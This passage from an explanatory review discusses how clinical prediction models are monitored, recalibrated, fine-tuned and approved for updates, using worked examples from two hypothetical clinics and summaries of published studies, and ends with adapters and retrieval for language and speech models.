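The weight is a judgement, and who should make it is an ethical question. In *Preparing for the bedside*, which concerns a model for depression after childbirth, the researchers kept the threshold below 50% because they assumed that following up a healthy mother does little harm. Using net benefit also means assuming that acting on a correct alert helps the patient. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites an ovarian cancer trial in which earlier detection of a rise in the blood marker CA-125 led to earlier chemotherapy but did not improve survival. An alert for that rise could be highly accurate and have a high calculated net benefit without improving survival.

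### How much a small community can measure

If Clinic B sees 1,000 patients a year and 2% have the condition, it has 20 cases a year from which to judge the alert. If the alert finds 16 of them, its sensitivity (the share of cases found) is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 points, and a 95% margin of about 17 points either way. With 98 false alerts, net benefit over that range runs from about −0.005 to +0.002. A year of data is therefore not enough to determine whether the alert is better than having no alert.

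Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 cases. This clinic would need more than twelve years to collect them, and its patients would have changed by then. Twelve clinics could collect that many in one year, but combining their cases would work only if the clinics were similar, which is in doubt.

When the data prove neither benefit nor harm, whether a clinic keeps an alert depends on its default. It will keep the alert if its policy is to run alerts until someone proves them harmful, and switch it off if its policy requires proof of benefit.

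### Sequential monitoring

Checking a model repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A monthly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time has about a 46% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Sequential monitoring sets the alarm limit so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at a chosen level.

A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose Clinic A wants at least 45% of its alerts to be right. It keeps a running total that starts at zero and never goes below it. Each false alert adds 0.45 and each correct one subtracts 0.55. While 47% of alerts are right, the total tends to drift towards zero. If the share drops to 30%, the total rises by an average of 0.15 per alert. With an alarm limit of 10, the alarm would sound after about 67 alerts, which is nearly five months at 170 alerts a year. A limit of 15 would cause fewer false alarms but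 lengthen the delay to about seven months. The clinic can't reduce both false alarms and delay without more data or a more sensitive measure.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, tried a version of the CUSUM on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They trained the model on records from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm came in late 2020, after the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs and Covid-19 had affected who had surgery and how healthy they were. The hospital couldn't tell from the alarm which of these was responsible.

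When the researchers kept retraining the model and monitored it from October 2020, no alarm sounded, and its c-statistic rose from 0.54 to 0.59. A c-statistic of 0.59 still means the model ranked risks poorly, so the lack of an alarm showed only that the predicted risks stayed about as accurate as before. In their simulations, retraining corrected small shifts quickly enough to delay the alarm, but it was too slow to delay it after a large shift.

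*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) recommends that laboratories set a warning threshold and a stop threshold in advance. Crossing one would trigger an investigation, a supervised update or, if patients were at risk, a suspension. Each update would need a plan for returning to the previous version. The paper proposes no universal number, because tolerable error depends on the task and on how the work is already done. Nobody has formally validated the proposed framework, but the arithmetic at the two clinics supports setting different thresholds for different uses. A rule that stopped any alert that was correct less than 20% of the time would be too lenient for some uses and too strict for others.

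### How acceptable updates add up to a worse model

Accepting updates carries a risk that monitoring a fixed model doesn't, because small losses can add up over successive updates. Suppose Clinic A accepts any new version that has a lower false-alarm rate than the current one and a sensitivity at most two percentage points lower. Each update lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points and the false-alarm rate by 0.1 points, so each one passes. After ten updates, sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 65%, the false-alarm rate has fallen only from 10% to 9%, and net benefit has fallen from 0.064 to 0.051.

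Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study this cumulative decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Drug trials often have to show only that a new drug is not much worse than the current one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, the small losses can accumulate. The problem is more pressing for software because manufacturers can propose new versions far more often. They may also have reasons to do so that are unrelated to patients, since competitors find it hard to compare their product with one that keeps changing.

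If each new version is compared with the current version, as in the example above, the standard can drop with every update. Always comparing with the original version limits how far below the original an accepted version should fall, but it also allows a version no better than the original to replace a much improved one. Both policies involve repeated testing, and if each test wrongly passes a bad version 5% of the time, fifty bad proposals lead to two or three bad approvals on average.

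The researchers designed two policies that control errors over the whole series of updates. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits ratios of bad approvals. Both test candidates against earlier approved versions as well as the current one, so they can detect a gradual decline in performance. They also allow only a limited amount of error, and each test uses up some of it, so a manufacturer can't get a bad version approved simply by submitting many. In simulations, performance regularly declined under the simple policies. The new policies controlled the decline and still accepted most of the useful updates that the simple ones did.

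These guarantees assume that the population and the data source stay constant. They are a good defence against bad updates in a stable hospital, but they don't cover the changes that make many operators want to update.

### Learning-to-approve

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, allows the population to change. The method, learning-to-approve, also gives the software the option of abstaining, which means making no prediction and leaving the case to the fallback. Abstaining has a fixed cost, δ, on the same scale as the loss from a wrong prediction. Each round works as follows:

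1. The developer proposes a new version, which joins a pool of earlier ones and doesn't change afterwards.
2. Several approval strategies each divide weight among the versions and the option to abstain. A cautious strategy always abstains, a reckless one always accepts the newest version, and others test versions on past data first.
3. The method averages the strategies' choices, giving more say to those that have done well. The result is a probability of abstaining and a weighted mix of versions that makes predictions the rest of the time.
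4. The operator collects outcomes for a new sample of patients and works out each strategy's loss.
5. The method multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

The constant λ sets how fast the weights change. For example, two strategies start with equal weights, λ is 1.6, and their losses in the first round are 0.3 and 0.1. Their weights after that round are 42% and 58%. After ten such rounds, the better strategy has 96% of the weight.

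The method has a safe fallback when every version performs badly, because always abstaining is one of its strategies. Feng proves that the expected average loss stays below δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. The proof requires a limit on how much the population can change between rounds and a random sample of patients with known outcomes in every round. In the simulations ε was 0.6δ, so the average loss could have been 60% higher than the loss from always abstaining and still met the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only an average over time, so it does not protect any particular group of patients.

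Simulated results were better than the bound. Feng simulated four situations, two with shifting populations and two with stable ones, over 50 rounds of 75 patients. No fixed strategy was best in all four, but learning-to-approve with twelve strategies matched or beat the best fixed one each time. The method abstained more often when the population shifted in ways designed to defeat ordinary statistical tests, and less often when the population was stable.

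Learning-to-approve had a smaller advantage on real records. When predicting deaths in intensive care at a Boston hospital, the loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. Accepting every quarterly update without testing gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while learning-to-approve reached about 0.08. The hospital had shifted the dates in its records to protect privacy, which may have hidden some of the change. In a second test, models predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews, and the error of a fixed model grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. The best strategy there was to repeat statistical tests, and learning-to-approve did almost as well. The method seems most useful to an operator who doesn't know in advance how much the population will change.

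In a clinic, the method's weak point is δ, the penalty for abstaining, because the right value depends on how well the fallback performs. If staff lose skill while the model is in use, abstaining does more harm but δ stays the same, so the method will abstain too often.

### Monitoring an alert that changes outcomes

Net benefit, like the c-statistic, can fall because an alert succeeds in preventing what it predicts. Suppose Clinic A's alert correctly predicts 80 complications, and the treatment it prompts prevents 60 of them. Those 60 are then recorded as false alerts, leaving 20 correct alerts and 150 false ones. Net benefit falls from +0.064 to −0.006, so a clinic that followed the rule would switch the alert off.

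Evaluating the model only on patients who received no extra treatment avoids counting prevented cases as errors, but most of those patients had low scores. Their average results are a poor guide to how the model performs on high-risk patients, and these averages also change whenever staff trust in the model rises or falls.

A conditional measure compares patients with the same score. The clinic checks whether about 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% had the complication, rather than what share of all predictions were right. Feng and colleagues, in the paper with the nausea model, prove that this works either if treatment depends only on the score or other recorded facts that the comparison takes into account, or if any bias stays constant. For example, doctors may treat patients who look ill, so that only 22% of untreated patients with a score of 30% have the complication.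 If that 8-point gap is constant, a rise from 22% to 27% still means that the underlying risk has gone up by 5 points.

Neither condition helps much when staff treat nearly every patient who has a high score, because few untreated patients are left to observe. In most of that paper's simulations, detection was slower when trust in the model was higher.

Causal adjustment goes further and is meant to estimate the average for all patients. If one in five patients of a certain kind goes untreated, each untreated one counts five times. Ensign and colleagues used the same weighting to correct police records, and it has the same weakness here. It fails if some kinds of patient always receive treatment, which is more likely the better the model is.

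Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared three measures for a simulated model of hospital readmission. They used each one both with ordinary records and with data from patients whose follow-up appointments a random draw had decided. The measures were:

- the average share of predictions that were right;
- the same share within chosen subgroups;
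- whether predictions for any subgroup were more extreme than the real risks.

Among the methods that adjusted for treatment, the third measure was the most likely to detect a decline across twelve settings. It needs no weights, but it can raise an alarm over a small subgroup, or over a fault the model has had since launch. Unadjusted monitoring was erratic. It sometimes raised an alarm first, but partly because the model's effect on treatment had already moved it closer to doing so.

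Randomisation sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the risk changed for patients without one. Most patients had no appointment under ordinary care, so assigning more of them to appointments left fewer patients without one in whom to detect the change.

### Withholding the score at random

Random withholding also supplies training data for the next version that the current model's scores have not influenced. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose withholding scores from a randomly chosen group of patients, the holdout set. Staff treat these patients according to best practice, and developers train the next version on their outcomes. Using patients who had a score but received no treatment would not be enough, because the score influenced which patients went untreated.

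Their example is ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Women with high scores take aspirin, which lowers their risk, so a version retrained on all women would underestimate the danger. But women in the holdout set go without the score, so some who would have received aspirin won't, and more of them will develop pre-eclampsia.

The size of the holdout set is a compromise between harm to the people in it and errors for everybody else. As an illustration, let going without a score cost one unit per person, and let the errors of a model trained on n people cost 100/n per person. In a population of N, the total cost is

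n + (N − n) × 100/n

which is lowest at n = 10√N. A population of a million would withhold the score from 1% of people, one of 10,000 from 10%, and one of 1,000 from 32%. Small communities therefore pay the most for clean data. At Clinic B, 32% of a year's patients would include about six cases, too few to train a model on.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that when a model is updated repeatedly in a changing population, the total cost of using a holdout set need grow no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the population size. At that rate, a population eight times as large has four times the total cost, or half as much per person. If a method's predictions stay slightly wrong on average, its total cost grows in direct proportion to N, so a holdout set has the lower total cost once N is large enough.

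They use this result to argue that withholding scores from some patients can be the more ethical choice, since every alternative spreads errors across the whole population. The argument is strong if the aim is to minimise total harm, but weaker for someone who thinks a pregnant woman should not go without a useful score for the sake of later patients. A holdout set has the further advantage that comparing its outcomes with everyone else's shows how well the fallback performs.

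### A threshold for deploying a change that can help or harm

Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, asks when a hospital should adopt a change that improves some systems and damages others. These systems search medical records for documents relevant to a question. They represent each text as a list of numbers and look for similar lists. The change, called whitening, rescales those numbers without any retraining.

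Mikkelsen used results for 13 configurations of the software on three collections of clinical texts. The score for each search was 1 if the right document came first, ½ if it came second, and so on. Whitening raised the average score of six configurations by 0.0757 and lowered that of the other seven by 0.0766. If p is the probability that whitening helps a given system, adopting it without a test is worthwhile when

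p × 0.0757 > (1 − p) × 0.0766

that is, when p is above 0.0766/(0.0757 + 0.0766), or about 0.50. The cost of the change, some €1,468 over five years, makes almost no difference to this. The threshold has the same form as the one behind net benefit. There, a false alert did 0.176 times as much harm as a correct one did good, and 0.176/1.176 gives back the 15% at which staff would act.

The figure is therefore 0.50 only because average gains and losses were about equal in this case. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.70 when Mikkelsen changed a technical setting of the whitening. It would be 0.20 if a gain in search quality were worth four times as much to patients as an equal loss, and 0.80 if it were worth a quarter as much. Nobody has measured which of these weightings is closer to how patients are actually affected.

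A hospital also could not determine its own p from published descriptions. Mikkelsen examined 55 published systems, none of which had been tested with whitening. Whitening harmed one configuration on the original texts but improved it on records from two American hospitals. A local test makes adoption safer. If a hospital tests first and adopts whitening only when the result is good, the required probability falls from 0.50 to 0.21 with one test condition (a set of documents and a type of query) and to 0.07 with six.

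A very small local test can be worse than none. When Mikkelsen drew samples of 10 documents, whitening passed the test for about two-thirds of the systems it harmed. That share fell to 30% with 30 documents, 14% with 50 and 3% with 75. These figures don't show that 75 is a safe minimum elsewhere, because the samples came from the same sets of 100 documents that supplied the correct answers, so larger samples were bound to match those answers more often.

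The study has no data on patient outcomes. Its 13 configurations were hand-picked, so the threshold has no margin of error. The study also assumes that the effect of whitening stays the same over time. A hospital whose records changed would have to repeat the test, and even a small change might make this necessary, since whitening helped one configuration on short extracts from patients' notes but harmed it on longer passages from the same notes.

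## Comparisons of local adjustment on stored records

An operator who decides to adjust a model must also choose how much of it to change. Researchers compare the options using stored records of patients whose outcomes are known. They take a model, apply it to records from a new hospital or a later year, adjust it in several ways, and check each version's predictions against what happened. Many models need some adjustment. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, of which 81% did worse on data from elsewhere. For nearly a quarter, the c-statistic fell by at least 0.1.

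### Formulas for adjusting a model

Suppose the model behind the alert at Clinics A and B also prints a risk for each patient. It is calibrated at Clinic A, where 10% of patients have the condition, and it gives a patient at Clinic B, where 2% do, a risk of 30%. The simplest correction uses only the two percentages. It works with odds, p/(1 − p), so a risk of 30% becomes 0.3/0.7 = 0.43:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the condition at Clinic B / odds at Clinic A)

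The odds of the condition are 0.02/0.98 = 0.020 at Clinic B and 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 at Clinic A, so the correction multiplies the patient's odds by 0.18. The new odds are 0.079, a risk of about 7%.

This correction is right only under label shift, where the clinics differ only in how common the condition is. But Clinic B might have fewer cases because its patients are younger. If the model already takes age into account, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% does have a 30% risk, and the corrected figure would be falsely reassuring. Clinic B can tell the two situations apart from its own records. Among 50 past patients with predictions near 30%, it should find about 4 cases if the correction is right and about 15 if it is wrong.

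Estimating the correction from local outcomes is safer, because the clinic doesn't have to know why the condition is rarer. Statisticians take the logarithm of the odds, written logit(p), and fit a single number, a, known as the intercept:

logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk)

They choose a so that the predicted number of cases matches the actual number. Without a correction, the model would expect about 75 cases among Clinic B's 1,000 patients, but there are only 20. An intercept of −1.69 lowers the prediction to 20. Since −1.69 is the logarithm of 0.18, the two methods agree under label shift. If the clinic's patients were merely younger, the predictions would already add up to roughly the right total, and a would be near zero.

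An intercept moves every prediction in the same direction. Some models are instead too extreme, with high risks that are too high and low risks that are too low, often because developers fitted them too closely to the training data. Adding a slope, b, corrects this:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a prediction of 90% becomes 82% and one of 2% becomes 6%.

None of these corrections changes the model's ranking of patients, provided b is positive, so a clinic that only wants better alerts can move the threshold without changing the scores. If staff at Clinic B want to test patients whose true risk is at least 15%, alerting at a printed risk of 49% selects the same people as correcting every score and alerting at 15%. The printed risks are still wrong, which matters if doctors or patients read them.

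Other methods go inside the model and can change the ranking. Re-estimation keeps the inputs, such as age and blood pressure, but fits their weights again:

logit(risk) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Fine-tuning a neural network starts from its existing parameters, θ, and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that reduces the error on local records:

θ(next) = θ(now) − η × slope of the local loss at θ(now)

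The learning rate, η, controls the size of each step. A full refit discards the old parameters and finds new ones from the new data alone. Fine-tuning keeps more of the old model, but if it goes too far, the network loses what it learned from the original, larger data set. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers guard against it by using a small learning rate, training only the network's last layer, or penalising large changes to the parameters.

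| Method | Local data and access it needs | Can it change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Scores for some dozens of local cases | No |
| Prevalence correction | How common the condition is in both places | No |
| Intercept | Predictions and outcomes, with at least some dozens of cases | No |
| Intercept and slope | The same, with more cases and a good spread of predicted risks | No, if the slope is positive |
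| Re-estimated weights | Inputs and outcomes, with perhaps ten or more cases per weight | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds of labelled records or more, and the model's parameters | Yes |
| Full refit | Enough data to build a model from nothing | Yes |

The figures in the table are rough guides, and the number of cases matters more than the number of patients. For a rare condition, the standard error of the intercept is about 1/√(number of cases). With Clinic B's 20 cases a year, that is 1/√20 = 0.22, so the patient's corrected risk of 7% could be from 5% to 11%, which is still much nearer the truth than 30%. Twenty cases are too few for re-estimation, because at ten cases per weight the clinic could fit only two weights.

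### Moving a model to other hospitals

*Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared three of these options at four NHS trusts, which are groups of English hospitals. The models identified Covid-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs. The researchers trained a small neural network at each trust and tested it at the other three, either unchanged, with a new threshold meant to catch 85% of cases, or after fine-tuning on half of the receiving trust's training records. They also trained a model for each trust only on its own data. The table gives averages over the models brought in from other trusts. Changing the threshold does not affect the c-statistic.

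| Trust | c-statistic, unchanged | Fine-tuned | Trained locally | Cases found, unchanged | New threshold | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning was the best way to adopt a ready-made model, and it had the highest c-statistic of the three options at every trust. But its advantage over a new threshold was small. A new threshold alone found about as many cases, though it may cause more false alarms, and a trust can set one without access to the model's internals. Models trained locally beat the fine-tuned ones at three of the four trusts, but they had twice as much training data.

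The exception was Bedfordshire, the smallest trust, where fine-tuning used only about 350 patients, about 43 of whom had Covid-19. A site this small has the most to gain from a model developed elsewhere, but the test there included 29 cases, too few to tell whether 0.925 is better than 0.902. The trust also had only 30 cases to set its threshold with, and a threshold that catches 85% of 30 cases might catch from about 72% to 98% in the long run.

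The "unchanged" models still received locally adjusted data. The researchers rescaled each trust's blood tests and vital signs to that trust's own average and spread, and filled gaps with its median values. This removes simple differences between trusts, such as a laboratory whose readings all run high. A hospital that fed in raw readings on the first day might see a larger drop in performance.

A single model trained on all four trusts together had a lower average c-statistic than the unchanged models at every trust except Birmingham, where the two were about equal. The networks were small and the records date from the first year or so of the pandemic, so the exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

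A newer and much larger comparison, published in JHEP Reports in 2026, moved a model called LIRIC between continents. LIRIC predicts liver cancer from ordinary health records 6 to 36 months before diagnosis. TriNetX's *Your Clinical AI Works in the U.S* summarises the results. TriNetX took part in the research, runs the network that supplied the records, and sells access to such data, so it has an interest in the conclusion that local data matter.

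LIRIC's neural network reached a c-statistic of 0.93 on the US data, which came from 64 health-care organisations and included 46,679 people with liver cancer and 1.1 million without. When the network was applied unchanged to records from 29 organisations in Brazil, Colombia, Georgia, India and Taiwan, its c-statistic fell to 0.84. Retraining it on those records raised the c-statistic to 0.92, and models trained only on those records reached 0.94. The non-US data included 5,992 cancers, which was apparently enough to train a model without starting from the American one, much as it was at the larger English trusts.

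These results group the five countries together, so one of them could have a poor result despite the average of 0.92. The post also gives no calibration figures for the retrained model, and a model with a high c-statistic can still produce many false alarms. At the threshold the researchers chose for the US, LIRIC found 48% of the cancers, and about one in 70 flagged patients developed the disease.

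### Keeping a model up to date

Changes over time seem to call for lighter adjustments than changes of place, at least when the main change is in how common the outcome is. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, studied 34,912 Covid-19 patients at 12 hospitals of Northwell Health in New York. Their models predicted whether a patient would be alive after 28 days. Survival rose from 77% among the early patients they used to build and first test the models to 89% among the 25,677 later ones, so a model that was never updated greatly underestimated the later patients' survival.

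The updating system worked on a sliding window of 2,000 patients:

1. It measured calibration in the window as the average gap between predicted and observed survival.
2. If the gap was more than 3 percentage points, it adjusted the model using the patients in the window.
3. The window moved on by 500 patients and the check began again.

The table compares adjustments for two of the models. One is the hospitals' own survival calculator, a regression, and the other is a set of decision trees built with XGBoost. The results are for all 25,677 later patients.

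| Adjustment | Calculator: calibration gap | c-statistic | Decision trees: calibration gap | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 0.758 | 10.9 points | 0.762 |
| Intercept | 2.1 | 0.753 | 1.5 | 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 1.6 | 0.755 | 1.6 | 0.759 |
| Re-estimated model | 1.4 | 0.749 | 1.5 | 0.749 |

For the calculator, changing one number gave more than nine-tenths of the improvement that re-estimation gave. This simple correction worked because the original gap of 12 points almost exactly matched the rise in survival. It also worked on the decision trees, because it needs only their output. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had to switch from XGBoost to a neural network, since tree-based models usually can't be fine-tuned without the original data.

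No method improved the ranking of patients, and the c-statistics fell slightly. Changing the intercept can't reorder patients within one period, so the fall must come from pooling patients whom the system scored under different corrections. Levy and colleagues chose to adjust the calculator's intercept and slope because this requires fewer patients than re-estimation and leaves fewer numbers to tune.

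A window of 2,000 patients is small for a group of 12 hospitals in a pandemic, and at the later death rate it contains about 220 deaths. Clinic B would need two years to fill the window, which would then contain 40 cases. The researchers also chose the window and the 3-point limit by testing alternatives on stored data, which a hospital facing a new disease cannot do.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of outcomes arriving late, which the Northwell system avoids by waiting 28 days. The researchers used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death in hospital within two weeks. To detect a shift without knowing who died, they ran the model on old and new patients and tested whether the distribution of its scores differed.

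The method detected changes at one hospital in how often staff ordered two blood tests, and a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. It found no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive test for heart damage. Because it uses only inputs and scores, it can't detect a change in risk among patients with the same inputs. For example, if a new treatment halved the death rate among patients whose recorded data looked the same as before, the scores would not change.

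Models trained at teaching hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but not the reverse. Unlike in the English study, pooling data from all seven hospitals raised the c-statistic by about 0.04 for both types. Community hospitals did slightly better still with a model trained only on community hospital data. Fine-tuning on hospitals of the same type helped at six of the seven. At the seventh, leaving out one other hospital's data gave the best result, so more data is not always better.

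Subasri and colleagues then replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day. Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best settings left 120 days between updates and trained on the previous 60 days of records. Training on longer periods led to forgetting and to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the sample along with the real ones.

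The paper reports that updating raised the c-statistic by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. That is hard to believe. A c-statistic can't exceed 1, so the locked model could have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the patient groups for which the paper gives results. An improvement is plausible, but one this large needs an explanation or a replication.

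Tzanis and Klontzas (2025), in *ReclAIm*, automated the whole cycle for medical images. When a user types a request in ordinary language, software agents built on a language model test an image classifier on new data, compare the result with its original score and fine-tune it if any measure has fallen by more than 5%. They tested the system on 18 classifiers of brain, chest and lung images, and eight had a drop above that limit. In the worst case on the heart-enlargement X-rays, the share of one class that the classifier recognised had fallen by 41%. Fine-tuning brought all of that classifier's measures back to within about 2% of their original values, but another classifier on the same X-rays recovered only partly.

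Most of these declines did not come from a changing population. Only the X-ray set for heart enlargement was split by date. In the other four sets, which produced six of the eight alarms, the "new" images were a random part of the same collection. In one of these random splits, a classifier's ability to recognise a class of chest scans dropped from 92% to 18%, which suggests an unstable model or a few patients who each supplied many images. The agents nevertheless diagnosed a decline and retrained. Tzanis and Klontzas acknowledge that these tests mainly show that the software runs as intended. Fine-tuning took about five minutes per model, so computing is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the system needs a correct diagnosis for every new image, which hospitals often get late or never.

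Replays also hold people's behaviour fixed. When Clinic B corrects a patient's risk from 30% to 7%, the patient falls below the 15% threshold at which staff order a test, and so would no longer be tested. Stored records can show that 7% is more accurate, but not whether staff would trust it, what they would do with the time saved, or what would happen to patients whose illness only the test would have found. Replaying records from before a model was in use also leaves out the feedback that retraining can create. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks of continual updating and call for trials on current patients.

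### The case for recurring local validation

If performance varies this much between places and periods, a good result at one hospital is weak evidence about the next. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) bases its argument for recurring local validation on this. A test on outside data supports claims only about the hospital that supplied the data, at that time. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests staff order, and there is little reason to expect those patterns to carry over. It is hard to pick a similar hospital and rely on its results, because nobody has a validated measure of similarity, and two hospitals with the same kinds of patients may have different equipment and routines.

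Youssef and colleagues therefore propose that each hospital test a model itself, starting with its past records, and keep repeating the test, as software companies already do with their own models. The hospital can also fine-tune the model on records from the silent phase before launch, when staff don't yet see the predictions. Youssef and colleagues think that even a small amount of local data can be valuable. As evidence, they cite a study in which a general model of patient deterioration learned to predict it in Covid-19 patients from data collected in the first weeks of the pandemic.

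*Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a procedure. Hospitals would repeat the test on a schedule, which could start out frequent and become less so if little changes. They would also repeat it after a safety incident or a change in equipment or routines, and whenever monitoring detects a shift. If performance has dropped, the manufacturer fine-tunes the model. Three of the four authors have posts at x-cardiac, a company that makes such devices, and their procedure gives the manufacturer a continuing role. Their reason is that a hospital can on its own stop using a product but usually lacks the technical access to fine-tune it.

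Local data are scarce. Even a full year of records is too little to judge the alert at Clinic B. If the clinic tested quarterly, it would have about five cases each time, and even a model that worked well could produce almost any result. Hellmeier and colleagues accept that rare outcomes are a problem and suggest data augmentation, which usually means adding altered copies of existing records. This can make fine-tuning more stable, but copies of 20 patients' records add no information about other patients.

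Local data can also contain errors that collecting more data won't fix. Suppose 4% of Clinic B's patients have the condition but its doctors diagnose only half of them. The records then show 2%, and recalibrating to them lowers the patient's estimated risk from 30% to 7%, when the correct figure is about 14%. Another local test would not reveal the error, because it would use the same incomplete diagnoses. Only an outside check would help, such as testing a random sample of patients whom the doctors had cleared.

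Overfitting is the easiest of these problems to manage, because the operator can choose a method that estimates fewer parameters. Scarce data is a stronger objection to fine-tuning than to testing. A small clinic could pool its test results with those of similar clinics, or adjust only the intercept and accept a wide margin of error. It would still detect a large error, such as 75 predicted cases against 20 real ones. Incomplete diagnoses are the most serious objection, because they undermine both the test and the adjustment.

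### Groups within the local community

An update that improves average performance can leave some people worse off. In the Toronto study, changes in how often staff ordered the two blood tests reduced the model's performance much more for some groups of patients than for others. After one of the changes, the c-statistic fell by 0.26 for people with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.23 for those with mental and developmental disorders. After the other, it fell by 0.16 for people with diseases of the digestive system and by 0.11 for those with cancers. A hospital that monitored only the overall c-statistic could easily underestimate these declines.

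Some changes meant to improve the Toronto model also affected groups unequally. Adding diagnosis codes as inputs raised its overall performance but widened the gaps between groups of diseases. Fine-tuning it on growing amounts of data from community hospitals steadily worsened its predictions for patients at teaching hospitals. A single version therefore can't suit both types of hospital, but using two versions means that similar patients get different scores depending on which hospital they are taken to.

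Levy and colleagues had a better result, with updated models that stayed well calibrated for both sexes and across racial groups through three variants of the virus. A single correction for everybody can keep a model well calibrated for every group only if the change it corrects has affected all the groups about equally.

Clinic B provides a numerical example of what happens otherwise. Suppose its 1,000 patients are in two groups of 500, with 16 cases in the first and 4 in the second, and the alert detects cases equally well in both.

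| | Real cases | Cases predicted before correction | Cases predicted after one shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 16 | 39 | 11 |
| Second group | 4 | 36 | 9 |
| Whole clinic | 20 | 75 | 20 |

After the correction, the clinic's total is exactly right. But the model, which used to overestimate risk in both groups, now underestimates it by about a third in the first group, and its estimates for the second are still more than double the true risk. If staff test everyone above a fixed risk, people in the first group will miss tests they should have had. Before the correction, the error led to needless tests in both groups.

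Fitting a separate intercept for each group would remove the bias, but the second group has only 4 cases. The standard error of its intercept is about 1/√4 = 0.5, so the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. Statisticians often compromise by moving each group's correction part of the way towards the shared one, and further when the group has fewer cases. The correction for the smallest groups therefore depends mostly on outcomes in other groups.

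## Experiments on fine-tuning language and speech models with local data

A clinic can correct a model's predicted risks by adjusting one or two numbers, but a wrongly transcribed sentence can't be fixed this way. Language models, which write text in response to text, and speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text, may work poorly for a community because their training data included little of its language or dialect. They may also handle the language well but lack local information, such as how a hospital writes its notes or which rules the benefit office applies. Developers can fine-tune the model on local examples, such as recordings with correct transcripts, or leave it unchanged and supply local documents with each question.

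### Full fine-tuning, adapters and supplied documents

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, also called weights. Most of those weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, leaves the matrices unchanged and trains a small addition to each one. With shorter names than in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025), the calculation is

output = XW + XAB

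Here X is the input to that part of the model and W is the original matrix. A and B are thin matrices that hold everything the model learns from the local data.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and B has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer. But everything it does must pass through eight numbers, which limits what it can change. A rank of 128 would need about a million weights. *Adaptive Fisher-Whitened Cross-Covariance for Low-Resource Speech Recognition* (2026) reports speech tests in which adapters of rank 128 came close to full fine-tuning, while rank 8 gave word error rates 2% to 8% worse than rank 128.

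Adapters are also easy to store. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a 35 MB adapter for a phone-sized language model. The adapter has 17.4 million weights, compared with 1.7 billion in the model. One copy of the model can serve many communities, each with its own adapter.

Retrieval-augmented generation changes no weights at all. It works in three steps:

1. The operator divides local guidelines, rules or past cases into short passages and indexes them.
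2. When somebody asks a question, search software picks the passages that match it best.
3. The model receives those passages together with the question and bases its answer on them.

If a benefit rule changes, the office replaces one document and the next answer can use the new rule. But this works only if the model understands the language and the search finds the right passage.

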